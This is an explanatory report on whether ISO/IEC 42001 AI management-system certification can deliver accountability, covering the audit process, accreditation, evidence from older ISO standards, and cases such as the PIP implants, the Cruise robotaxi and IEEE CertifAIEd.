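# Can ISO/IEC 42001 and AI standards certification carry AI accountability?

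## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is and how it is issued

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its artificial intelligence (AI). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. An organisation that follows the standard can hire an independent firm, known as a certification body, to audit it, and the firm issues a certificate if the audit goes well. Companies show the certificate to customers and regulators as evidence that they handle AI responsibly. Critics doubt that it is adequate evidence, which raises the question of whether such a certificate can hold anyone to account for what an AI system does.

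Whether certification can carry AI accountability depends on what accountability means. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described it in 2007 as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This gives a test with four parts: who answers, to whom, for what, and with what consequences. A company that only publishes a list of AI principles does poorly on this test. It has named itself and its aims, but nobody has the standing to question it, and it faces no consequences if it falls short.

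### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, procedures and records with which an organisation governs the AI it builds or uses. ISO (2025) defines the term to cover the provision, development and use of AI systems, so the same standard applies to a laboratory that trains a large model and to a bank that buys software to screen loan applications.

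The bank has to meet the requirements in clauses 4 to 10. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) notes that ISO uses the same clause structure for quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). Under clause 4, the bank decides which of its activities the management system covers and what role it has towards the AI, here that of a user. Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 covers planning for risks and objectives, and clause 7 covers staff, skills and documents. Under clause 8, the bank carries out what it planned. Clause 9 requires it to monitor the results, audit itself and report the findings to its management, and clause 10 requires it to correct what went wrong. The bank then starts again from the corrected plan, in a cycle managers know as plan-do-check-act.

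Two assessments give the loop its content. In the AI risk assessment, the organisation identifies what could go wrong, judges how likely and how serious each risk is, and decides how to treat it. The AI system impact assessment deals with what the system could do to individuals, groups and society. For the bank, a model that grows less accurate as the economy changes is an obvious entry in the first. The applicant whom the model wrongly turns down belongs in the second. Tamura (2025), in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, describes the impact assessment as a precursor to the work on risk, and both then determine which controls the organisation adopts. (Tamura is a manager at Schellman, a certification body, and so writes as a seller of audits.)

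The controls come from Annex A of the standard, which lists 38 under nine objectives. These cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. Many controls require an organisation to have a process, such as one for recording where data came from or for letting staff report concerns. Annex A sets no maximum error rate or minimum test score. Dhiman points out that the standard leaves what counts as a high or unacceptable risk to context, contract or law.

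An organisation does not have to apply every control. It lists the controls it applies in a statement of applicability and gives reasons for leaving out the others. The certificate must cite the version of the statement it is based on. But the organisation does not have to publish the statement, so a customer who has seen the certificate may not know which controls the organisation applies.

### From scope to certificate

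The bank must first decide the scope of the certificate. According to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* by the AIQI Consortium, an industry group on AI quality, the certified "organisation" can be a single department, so the bank could seek a certificate for its lending department alone. But the certification body must make sure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the risk assessment covers outside services on which the system depends. These rules appear in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist in which India's accreditation board for certification bodies reproduces, clause by clause, the requirements that auditors have to meet.

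The certification body then works out how long the audit should take. NSAI, the Irish standards authority, starts from the number of staff who work on any part of the AI life cycle, then adjusts for the characteristics of the organisation and its AI systems.

In stage 1 of the audit, the auditors mostly read documents: the scope, the policies, the methods for assessing risk and impact, and the statement of applicability. They also meet the people who run the management system. According to Tamura, this takes one or two days. The auditors report any weak points, and the bank typically has four to twelve weeks to deal with them before stage 2. If more than six months pass before stage 2, the bank may have to repeat stage 1.

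One aim of stage 2, in the wording that NABCB reproduces, is to confirm that the client "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". The auditors interview the people responsible for individual controls, observe processes and read records. At the bank they might ask the head of lending who can overrule the model, watch a loan officer handle a refusal, and check some files for evidence of the human review that the bank's procedure requires. Tamura gives three to nine days or more for this stage. Sigman (2025), also writing for Schellman, gives one to three weeks in *ISO 42001*, depending on the scope.

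According to Tamura, auditors cover every Annex A control within the scope at the first audit. They look at only a sample of the evidence for each control, and the audit rules require them to tell the client at the closing meeting, and to state in their report, that this leaves some uncertainty. Before the audit, the certification body asks the client whether any records, source code or raw data are too confidential to share. It must then judge whether it can do an adequate audit without them, and if it cannot, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. Auditors may use methods beyond interviews, observation and document review, but no clause in NABCB's checklist requires them to run tests on an AI system.

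The auditors record each failure to meet a requirement as a nonconformity. The certification body must verify that the bank has corrected any major nonconformity before issuing a certificate. For a minor one, the bank needs only an acceptable plan to correct it. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to issue the certificate.

The certificate is valid for three years. The auditors return for a surveillance audit in each of the first two years after the decision, the first within twelve months. Tamura expects these visits to last two to five days or more, and the auditors often check only a sample of the controls. They must always look at the bank's internal audits and management reviews, its handling of complaints, its follow-up on earlier nonconformities, and its public references to the certificate. A full recertification audit takes place before the three years end.

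The certification body must suspend the certificate if the bank's management system fails persistently or seriously, or if the bank refuses a surveillance audit. If the bank does not resolve the problem in time, the certification body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope. The certification body, which imposes the scheme's sanctions, is the forum in Bovens's sense, and the bank answers to it largely in private. The audit report goes to the bank, and the certification body must keep nearly everything it learns confidential. Outsiders can ask whether a certificate is valid and what it covers. They can also complain to the certification body, which must then consider whether the bank's management system is effective. The certification body, the bank and the complainant decide together whether to make the outcome public.

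### Who checks the auditors

Two further standards bind the certification bodies. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certification of all management systems and sets out the two-stage audit, the three-year cycle and the confidentiality rules. ISO and IEC added the AI-specific ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires an auditor to have at least four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, but only one year of work with AI. Auditors also need 24 hours of training and some earlier experience of auditing management systems. The team as a whole must understand machine learning, data quality, bias and impact assessment, but no member has to master all of these subjects. The team leader should have taken part in at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. For up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits are accepted instead, so some people who lead AI audits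 today may have learned auditing in information security.

ISO/IEC 42006 also bars a certification body from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, from doing their internal audits, and from outsourcing the certification work. The certification body must carry insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. This must cover damage from an organisation's breach of its duties under ISO/IEC 42001, but a note in the standard excludes product liability.

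Each certificate must state that it "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services". Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a client may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or suggest that the certification body has certified a product. A firm that wants a mark on an AI product needs a separate product certification scheme. According to ISO, assessors in such a scheme can use an existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice. The bank may therefore advertise that it has a certified AI management system for lending, but not that it has a certified lending model.

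An accreditation body checks whether a certification body follows these rules. According to Sigman, it reviews the certification body's methods and the competence of its staff, watches it conduct an audit, and repeats these checks every year. Accreditation bodies also recognise one another's work. TRECCERT, a company that certifies individuals, reports that a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, has run the worldwide arrangement for this recognition since January 2026.

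A firm can issue certificates without accreditation, which caused some of the early confusion in the market. Sigman recalls an organisation that claimed to have the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before the final text of the standard was published. A buyer assessing a certificate should therefore look first for the name of the accreditation body.

The accreditation of BSI, the British standards and certification company, shows how recently the system took shape. On 9 December 2024, BSI (2024) announced that the Dutch accreditation body, the Raad voor Accreditatie (RvA), had accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI had certified its first client, KPMG Australia, the month before. ISO/IEC 42006 was published seven months after the December announcement, so the RvA cannot have relied on the finished AI-specific rules. On 17 November 2025, BSI (2025) announced accreditation by the United Kingdom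 Accreditation Service (UKAS), and on 10 March 2026, BSI (2026) announced accreditation by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States.

UKAS developed the British accreditation through a pilot, in which it set up a technical advisory committee, hired specialists, and sent assessors to watch audits in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India. In September 2025 UKAS named seven certification bodies that were close to completing the process: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK. Another twelve had applications under way. BSI was the first to complete the process. The pilot has ended, and UKAS now handles applications as part of its ordinary *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* work.

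Other certification bodies gained their accreditation elsewhere. In Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs*, Schellman says it was the first certification body that ANAB accredited for the standard. The German firm DQS (2026) announced its ANAB accreditation on 26 February 2026, twelve days before BSI. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand had accredited four certification bodies by September 2026.

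### How many certificates there are, and who holds them

There is no good count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO's yearly survey is the usual source for such figures, but its 2024 edition covers 16 standards and ISO/IEC 42001 is not among them. For comparison, the survey found 96,709 valid certificates for information security under ISO/IEC 27001, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013&2022 Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025). Any total drawn from IAF CertSearch, the global database of accredited certificates, is likely to be too low. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, does not require certification bodies to enter their certificates there, and its *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* warns that doing so voluntarily may even be inadmissible.

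In an October 2025 survey by BSI, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits, 26% of business leaders said that their organisation was taking steps to align with the standard. Taking such steps falls far short of passing an audit.

Several large AI developers hold certificates. AI CERTs, a vendor of AI credentials, names Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic but doesn't give the scope of their certificates. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* adds IBM, for its Granite models, and dates Anthropic's certificate to January 2025. It also calls Anthropic's certificate the first, which cannot be right because KPMG Australia and Amazon both had theirs in November 2024.

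Amazon's cloud business, AWS, is more exact and names the services its certificate covers, which are Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Textract and Transcribe turn scanned documents and speech into text, and Q Business is an assistant for office work. Bedrock gives customers access to models from several developers, including some of Amazon's competitors. For other companies' models, the certificate covers how Amazon manages the service, not how those companies trained them. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings.

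## The case for relying on certification

Most of those who argue for ISO/IEC 42001 certification earn money from it. BSI and the Norwegian certification body DNV sell the audits, and UKAS charges certification bodies to accredit them. Certified organisations have paid for their certificates and use them to win business. Their arguments may still be right, but they need testing against evidence from people with less at stake, and nearly all of that evidence concerns older standards.

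### What supporters argue

Supporters start from responsibility inside the organisation. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies on accountability for applications built on large language models. It reports that organisations routinely deploy these applications without a named person who answers for them, a record of how an output was produced, or a set way to correct it. Of these gaps, certification most directly addresses the lack of a named person. BSI's sales page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, promises "clear responsibilities for AI decisions and oversight". At the bank from the previous section, one manager would be responsible for the risk that the lending model turns down creditworthy applicants. That manager would have to keep the assessments and approvals an auditor asks to see, and a court or regulator could later demand the same records. The bank could do all this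 without a certificate, but certification adds an outsider who checks that it does.

A second argument is that one standard can cover many kinds of AI and keep up as they change. DNV's *Navigating AI Governance and Assurance* notes that nobody can predict every outcome when designing a system, so an organisation needs a way to keep reassessing it. The standard applies to organisations of any size in any sector, and a company that already runs a quality or information security system can build on it. Chaturvedi and colleagues give a reason to prefer continued reassessment to a single inspection. Developers update models after release, and their customers change the instructions and data they give them, so the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running a week later. When the bank's lending model changes, its old test results go out of date, but the duty to reassess it still applies.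 ISO can also revise the standard, as it did in April 2026 with ISO 14001, its standard for environmental management. But committees take years over a revision and AI developers release new models every few months, so the certified organisation has to do most of the adapting.

Buyers have their own reason to want certificates. Most organisations buy AI instead of building it, as the British technology trade association techUK notes in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), and few can test what they buy. According to techUK, investors now ask for evidence of assurance, insurers take it into account, and procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts. A bank buying loan-screening software can demand a certificate at little cost to itself, and a supplier that wants the contract then has to undergo an audit.

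Simon Newcomb, head of AI at the Australian law firm Clayton Utz, said that clients increasingly ask how the firm manages the risks of AI, and that its certificate is part of the answer (So, 2026, *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first*). He added that the auditor had found the firm to operate at "the highest levels of best practice". That claims too much, because an ISO/IEC 42001 audit establishes whether an organisation meets the requirements and does not rank it against others. When BSI (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, it cited its February 2025 survey of 8,911 working professionals in eight countries, in which 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. That figure could also mislead, because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not validate any tool.

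The last argument for certification is that a buyer who insists on an accredited certificate at least knows that someone has checked the auditor. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, which covers ways of measuring and communicating whether AI is trustworthy, and says the quality of what they sell is unclear. BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers whose assessments could differ radically in depth, and noted that many providers are themselves AI developers, which raises doubts about their independence. The warning is sound, but BSI issued it to promote a standard that it sells, that British experts it convened had helped to write, and that governs a service it offers.

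### Whether certification changes conduct

A certificate is worth much less if certified organisations would have behaved the same way without it. There is little evidence on ISO/IEC 42001 itself. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers argue for most accountability mechanisms without measuring the mechanisms' effects. Older management-system standards have a longer record, and some of the studies of them are good.

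*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared Californian companies that adopted the ISO 9001 quality standard with similar companies that did not, nearly 1,000 in all. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not. The study is therefore good evidence that certified companies do well, but weaker evidence that they become safer. Even careful matching may miss differences in management that lead some companies both to seek certification and to prosper.

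ISO 14001 is a closer comparison because it aims to reduce harm to outsiders and, like ISO/IEC 42001, sets no maximum for that harm. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than the others did. The result held after Potoski and Prakash controlled for each facility's past emissions and legal record and adjusted for the possibility that cleaner facilities are more likely to seek certification. However, only about 150 facilities in the sample were certified.

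Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, also found that certification reduced the time facilities spent in breach of government regulations. They compare the standard to a club. To join, a facility spends $25,000 to more than $100,000 on setting up a management system and having it audited, and in return it gains a reputation that non-members cannot claim. They conjecture that the management system helps facilities that break the rules out of ignorance, while the outside audit deters those that break them on purpose. Their data show the improvement but not its cause.

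Other researchers have found less benefit. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025) lists sixteen studies that used measured environmental data instead of managers' opinions. Eight report an improvement, six report no significant effect, and two have mixed results. Four of the six that found no significant effect made simple comparisons between groups in samples of 126 or fewer, and could easily have missed a moderate effect. But King and colleagues also found no significant relationship in 2005, with 7,899 facilities, the largest sample on the list. The favourable studies have faults too, and one had no uncertified facilities to compare with.

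How seriously facilities apply the standard may account for some of the disagreement. Aravind and Christmann's 2011 study of 72 American facilities found no significant difference overall between certified and uncertified ones. Facilities that had implemented the standard thoroughly performed better than uncertified ones, but those that had implemented it poorly did not. Both groups held the same certificate, so an outsider could not have used it to tell them apart. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how far to comply. Their choice depended on their own capabilities, what customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from customers.

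Reviews of the wider literature look more favourable than they should. *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2017) examined 94 papers published up to 2015. Of the 16 papers on air pollution, 63% reported a benefit, as did 84% of the 19 on waste. But 81% of all the papers measured environmental impact by asking people for their views, mostly environmental managers, who often run the system being assessed. Only 14% used pollution databases.

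The most recent evidence is moderately encouraging. *Greener standards, cleaner production?* also reports new results for 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022. Its estimates imply that a company with all its sites certified used about 16% less energy per unit of output than it would have with none, although the margin of error runs from about 2% to 29%. Greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy were also lower. *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026), published by the Estonian standards body EVS, describes preliminary research by the Standards Council of Canada that found a similar pattern among countries. Both bodies have an interest in the result, and a correlation between countries cannot show what certified companies did. Together, the studies suggest that certification improves conduct where managers implement the standard seriously, and that the average effect is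 probably positive but modest.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

ISO/IEC 42001 shares its structure and general audit rules with these standards, so the managerial benefit should carry over. A bank that has to list every AI system it uses and assess the risks of each will probably find some it had overlooked.

The conditions around the standard differ more. Most of the American studies relied on the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database of the chemicals that individual facilities emit. No comparable database records the harm done by individual organisations' AI systems, and Chaturvedi and colleagues found no shared measures of accountability either. Nobody can yet repeat the emissions studies for AI, and the bank's auditors have no common scale for judging whether its lending has become fairer. The facilities that Potoski and Prakash studied also had to obey the Clean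 Air Act, which was enforced through inspections and penalties. Their findings show what a voluntary standard adds to a law, but are little guide to how it would work where the law is weak or missing.

The Chinese findings complicate the argument about buyers. Firms complied more fully when customers monitored them, but a buyer that asks for a certificate because it cannot examine the product would struggle to monitor its supplier. It could ask for more than the certificate, for example by requiring the statement of applicability and the latest audit report in the contract.

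### The client pays, and the report stays private

The organisation under audit chooses and pays the certification body. A strict body may lose clients to a lenient one, and outsiders have trouble telling them apart because audit reports are confidential. Boiral and colleagues cite earlier research on ISO 14001 in China that described some certification bodies there as unscrupulous and profit-oriented. Reputable firms face commercial pressure too. DNV advertises auditors who "take a pragmatic approach" and listen to what the customer needs, while taking care to assess compliance.

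Defenders of certification answer concerns about conflicts of interest by pointing to the impartiality rules, especially the ban on advising clients, and to the accreditation body, which can act against a certification body that breaks them. BSI, for example, sells training and pre-certification assessments as well as certification. Under the ban, it may point out gaps in a client's system but may not design the remedy. These safeguards address the most obvious conflicts, but certification bodies still depend on their clients' fees, and accreditation bodies on fees from certification bodies.

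There is a reasonable case for keeping audit reports confidential. Potoski and Prakash note that an environmental audit can uncover breaches of the law, and that companies may be reluctant to look for problems if regulators can punish them for what they disclose. A bank that expected its audit report to be published would show the auditors less. This is a reason to protect the details, but a short public summary of the controls examined and the major failures found would do little to make companies less candid.

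The scheme penalises organisations by suspending or withdrawing their certificates, which works largely by damaging their reputations. There is no well-known case of a certification body withdrawing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. This may mean that certified organisations have behaved well, that auditors are lenient, or only that the scheme is young. The certificates that KPMG Australia and Amazon obtained in November 2024 are not due for full renewal until late 2027. Withdrawals could also go unnoticed, since no public register is complete. A supplier has less reason to fear losing its certificate if its customers never hear about it.

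### The British government's more cautious position

The British government wants a large market for independent AI assurance. In its September 2025 roadmap, it considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance firms: supporting a profession whose members hold personal qualifications, certifying the methods the firms use, or accrediting the firms themselves. It chose to begin with the profession. It considered certification and accreditation promising, but thought the market was not mature enough to get their full benefit.

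The roadmap's second option, "process certification", is a quality mark for an assurance firm's own methods, such as how it audits a model for bias. It does not certify a client's management system. The government objected that certification is slow and expensive. In cybersecurity, it takes six months to a year under the Common Criteria scheme, which deters small firms. The government also noted that assurance firms often combine methods to suit each client. It added that experts still disagree about good practice, so a certificate could imply a consensus that does not exist and make it harder for firms to change their methods later.

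The government thought it would be difficult to write general accreditation requirements for firms that offer such different services. It suggested that assurance firms might instead obtain accredited certificates for their own management systems, which it considered the most feasible near-term step. It mentioned the UKAS pilot for ISO/IEC 42001, but described such efforts as limited in scope and expected the shortage of suitable standards to reduce their effect. UKAS nevertheless presented the pilot as a direct contribution to the government's aims. The roadmap did not cover certification of AI products.

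The roadmap also addressed auditors' access to information. Assurance firms told the government that they often cannot get what they need, because clients want to protect trade secrets or do not know how much to share. The government promised to map what each type of assurance requires, from documents alone to full access to a model's inner workings, and to consider how to put the resulting guidelines into practice. It also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods.

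In June 2026, the government-backed AI Assurance Consortium began work, chaired by BCS, the British professional body for computing. In its first year it is to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and the promised map of information needs. A scheme for certifying individual professionals would come later, probably starting with AI auditors. techUK, which leads the consortium's industry group, found an appetite for assurance in every sector it consulted, but concluded that "the profession to deliver it credibly" does not yet exist.

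## The case that certifying a process cannot show that a system is safe

The main criticism of ISO/IEC 42001 certification is that an honest organisation with a strict auditor can still release an unsafe system and keep its certificate. The auditor examines the organisation and need not test its models. The standard sets no minimum performance and lets the organisation decide which risks are acceptable, so the organisation can judge an unsafe system acceptable, document that judgement properly and still comply.

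In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) add that ISO/IEC 42001 does not classify the ways AI fails or score how exposed a system is to failure. They are promoting their own scoring method, but the standard does lack both. They also cite two studies that found gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted the standard, but an organisation could make all of those gains without its AI becoming any safer.

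A narrow scope can make the problem worse. A software company might seek a certificate for the department that runs its AI products and leave out the one that trains the models. The certification body should refuse such a scope if the omission is significant, but it relies mostly on the company for information. According to the AIQI Consortium, a new firm may be able to get a certificate before it is fully operational if it can show that its policies and procedures are in place. Its auditors would then have few records of how its AI behaves in use.

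### A hiring tool with a documented bias

A hypothetical firm sells a tool for screening job applications. In a test with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, the tool passes 600 from the first group and 420 from the second, so the ratio of pass rates is 0.70. A common American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. To reach 0.80, the tool would have to pass 480 applicants from the second group. The firm has recorded 0.65 as its acceptable minimum, which requires only 390.

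An auditor could object to many things here. The firm may never have measured the ratio, or may have used test data that its own procedure rules out. Its impact assessment may have ignored the rejected applicants. The person who approved the minimum may have had no authority to do so. If the firm's AI policy promises equal treatment, the auditor can ask how a minimum of 0.65 fits that promise. If a law or contract requires 0.80, the auditor can ask why the firm overlooked it. If the ratio later fell to 0.62 and the firm did nothing, it would be breaking its own rule, a clear nonconformity.

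But if the firm has done all this properly, no clause lets the auditor withhold the certificate because 0.65 seems too low. The auditor can only suggest a higher minimum as an improvement.

Defenders of certification can reply that the record names the person who accepted the risk and gives their reasons. Without a management system, the firm might never have calculated the ratio, and a rejected applicant who sued would have found that nobody had decided whether to accept the risk. This is a real gain for accountability, but the record helps the applicant only after the harm, and only if a court or regulator obtains it. The applicant cannot see the record and may not know it exists.

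### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants, which from 2003 belonged to the strictest class of medical device in European law. PIP needed approval from a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state designates to assess products before they are sold. It chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system and examine the design of the implants. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* notes that TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

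By the end of 2002, PIP was filling implants with an unauthorised gel to save money. A government inspection uncovered the fraud in March 2010. By then the implants were rupturing at an abnormal rate, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. PIP became insolvent, so patients turned to TÜV Rheinland for compensation.

One of them was Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received her implants in Germany in 2008. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. Two German courts rejected her claim. The second held that announced visits were enough if there was no suspicion, and that the notified body's work was not meant to protect patients. Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU court what the law required.

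According to the EU court's press summary, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that the body's involvement was meant to protect patients, but that national law determined when patients could claim damages.

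French courts took ten years to settle that question. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland and its French sister company liable in 2013. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence found no fault in 2015, but France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, quashed that ruling in 2018 and sent the case to Paris (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). In a separate case in February 2021, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV Rheinland liable, and the Paris court also found against it that May. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it could not have detected the fraud through the tasks the law gave notified bodies (Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Prothèses PIP*).

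The Cour de cassation confirmed the firm's liability on 25 May 2023, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. In *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), one of its rulings that day, it held that a notified body that has signs of a problem must check the devices or the purchase records, or visit unannounced. The appeal court had found that the auditors should have noticed discrepancies in PIP's accounts of raw materials in November 2004. The appeal court had also held them responsible for implants sold since April 2001, before the fraud began, but the Cour de cassation (2023) overturned that part of the judgment.

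PIP deceived its auditors, and most firms with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate presumably do not. But in other respects the safeguards are weaker for AI. TÜV Rheinland had a legal right to visit unannounced and ask for tests, and it had to examine the product's design as well as the quality system, yet it missed the fraud for years. The French courts could also hold it to duties under medical device law. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so a person harmed by a certified firm's AI would first have to persuade a court that the certification body owed them a duty.

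The duty to follow up warning signs would be useful for AI too. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors already have to look at how a client handles complaints. Repeated complaints from rejected applicants could alert the hiring firm's auditor, much as the accounts should have alerted PIP's auditor.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then began to pull over, as programmed, with the pedestrian still underneath. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) use the accident in *CEDAR-42001* to examine how much an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can reveal about a machine that acts in the physical world.

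They broke clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 questions. For each one, an assessor decides whether the organisation conforms, then scores the practice from 0 to 4 on five aspects, including how well the organisation monitors it, improves it and coordinates it across the parts of the machine. The assessor also notes where any weakness lies, for example in the sensors, control software or human supervision.

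Surve and colleagues first tried the method on Meridian Robotics, a robot company they invented. Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions, or 89.9%. Only 49 of those 143 practices, or 34.3%, reached "high assurance", which meant an average score of at least 2.5 for monitoring, improvement and coordination. Under other reasonable definitions, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. These percentages don't show how common the gap between conformity and high assurance is among real companies, because the researchers wrote Meridian's records and chose the thresholds themselves. A more informative finding is that 127 of the 159 questions concerned the governance of the organisation, and only 32 covered all the parts of its robots and the people supervising them.

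Meridian is also a poor example of a certified firm with unsafe robots, because it could not have been certified until it corrected its seven major nonconformities. Its records contained gaps that a competent auditor should catch. For instance, it did not monitor its models in use, and it had excluded from the audit's scope the network that carried stop commands to its robots.

Surve and colleagues assessed Cruise from public reports on the accident, which let them answer only 51 of the 159 questions. They recorded a nonconformity on 50 of those. The high share may partly reflect the sources, since accident reports concentrate on failures and rarely describe what a company did well. Cruise could not have held a certificate at the time of the accident, because ISO and IEC published the standard two months later.

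The method sorted the failures into four areas. The car lost track of the pedestrian's position, its control software moved the car when it should have stayed still, the remote staff could not intervene in time, and Cruise's management failed in how it escalated and reported the accident. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit is well suited to finding weak reporting procedures. But finding the dangerous manoeuvre before the accident would have required testing or simulating what the car did with a person underneath it. An auditor could have asked whether Cruise ran such tests, but would not have run them. Surve and colleagues present their method as a way to decide where technical testing is needed, and do not claim that it would have predicted the accident.

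### Certifying the system instead

One remedy is system-level certification, in which an independent body certifies a particular AI system against stated criteria. IEEE, the international professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, runs one such scheme, CertifAIEd. Its four sets of criteria cover transparency (whether people can find out how the system works), accountability (who remains responsible for it), algorithmic bias and privacy.

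IEEE's *AI Ethics Certification* describes a procedure in which an assessor authorised by IEEE works with the client to identify the system's ethical risks and choose the criteria that apply. The client collects evidence for each criterion, the assessor comments on it, and the client then writes a "Case for Ethics" explaining how the system meets the criteria. A separate certifier reviews this document and decides whether to grant the mark. Because the assessor helps build the case, the scheme's independence depends on the certifier.

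Wiener Stadtwerke, a utility group owned by the City of Vienna, built the first system to go through the process, a tool that sorted more than 1,000 customer emails a day into about 15 categories. Five IEEE experts rated the risk as low and applied only some of the accountability criteria, 43 in all. The company responded with a 150-page Case for Ethics and passed in 2021. IEEE published a favourable account of the pilot, written by a data scientist at the company. On its European site, IEEE calls Vienna the first city in the world to earn the mark, though the certificate covers only the email sorter.

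TÜV SÜD, a German testing company separate from TÜV Rheinland, later issued a certificate to Digicust, an Austrian start-up whose AI automates customs clearance. Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* (2024) reports that the assessment took about a year and covered technical features as well as ethics. Neither example shows how the scheme would deal with a system that decides who gets a job or a loan.

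CertifAIEd requires test results for high-impact systems, but the client supplies them. Under IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* (2022), the client defines an acceptable level of performance and provides tests or audit reports to show that the system reaches it. It must also justify the bias thresholds that trigger an intervention. The assessor scores the evidence for most requirements from 1 to 5, and 3 is usually a pass. The published criteria do not require the assessor or certifier to run any tests, and they set no minimum for the ratio in the hiring example. The invented firm could therefore submit its 0.65, but it would have to defend the figure, and the assessor could give it a failing score. This is a clear improvement on an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, but the outcome would depend on the assessor's judgement.

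A test of a real system supports both the case for testing and the worry about thresholds. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to assess software that recognises emotions in faces and was originally built for an art installation. The original model's documentation reported its accuracy in choosing between four emotions, which was about 54% in their reconstruction. Testing revealed that the model's average confidence was only about 27%, barely above the 25% that would result from giving all four emotions equal probability. An operator could not have used these scores to tell which answers to trust, although low confidence does not make an answer wrong.

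Autischer and colleagues then built a better model and gave it a pass for reliability and fairness. It was right 68% of the time overall, above the 60% minimum, but only 45.6% of the time for people aged 70 and over. They accepted this because they could not find more training data and older people were not the installation's main audience. They disclosed the gap and said it would need fixing before certification for other uses. But the people who built the model also decided which of its failures were acceptable, as the hiring firm did. An assessment of a system prevents this only if someone else sets the threshold or has the power to reject the system.

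### When the model changes

A system-level certificate also covers only the version of the system that the assessor examined. Suppose the hiring firm raises its ratio to 0.85, obtains a certificate and retrains the model a month later. The new model might have a ratio of 0.85 or 0.60, and nobody can tell which without repeating the test. The problem is worse if the tool relies on another company's language model, which that company may update on its own schedule. If an assessment took as long as the Digicust one, the system could change several times before the certificate was issued.

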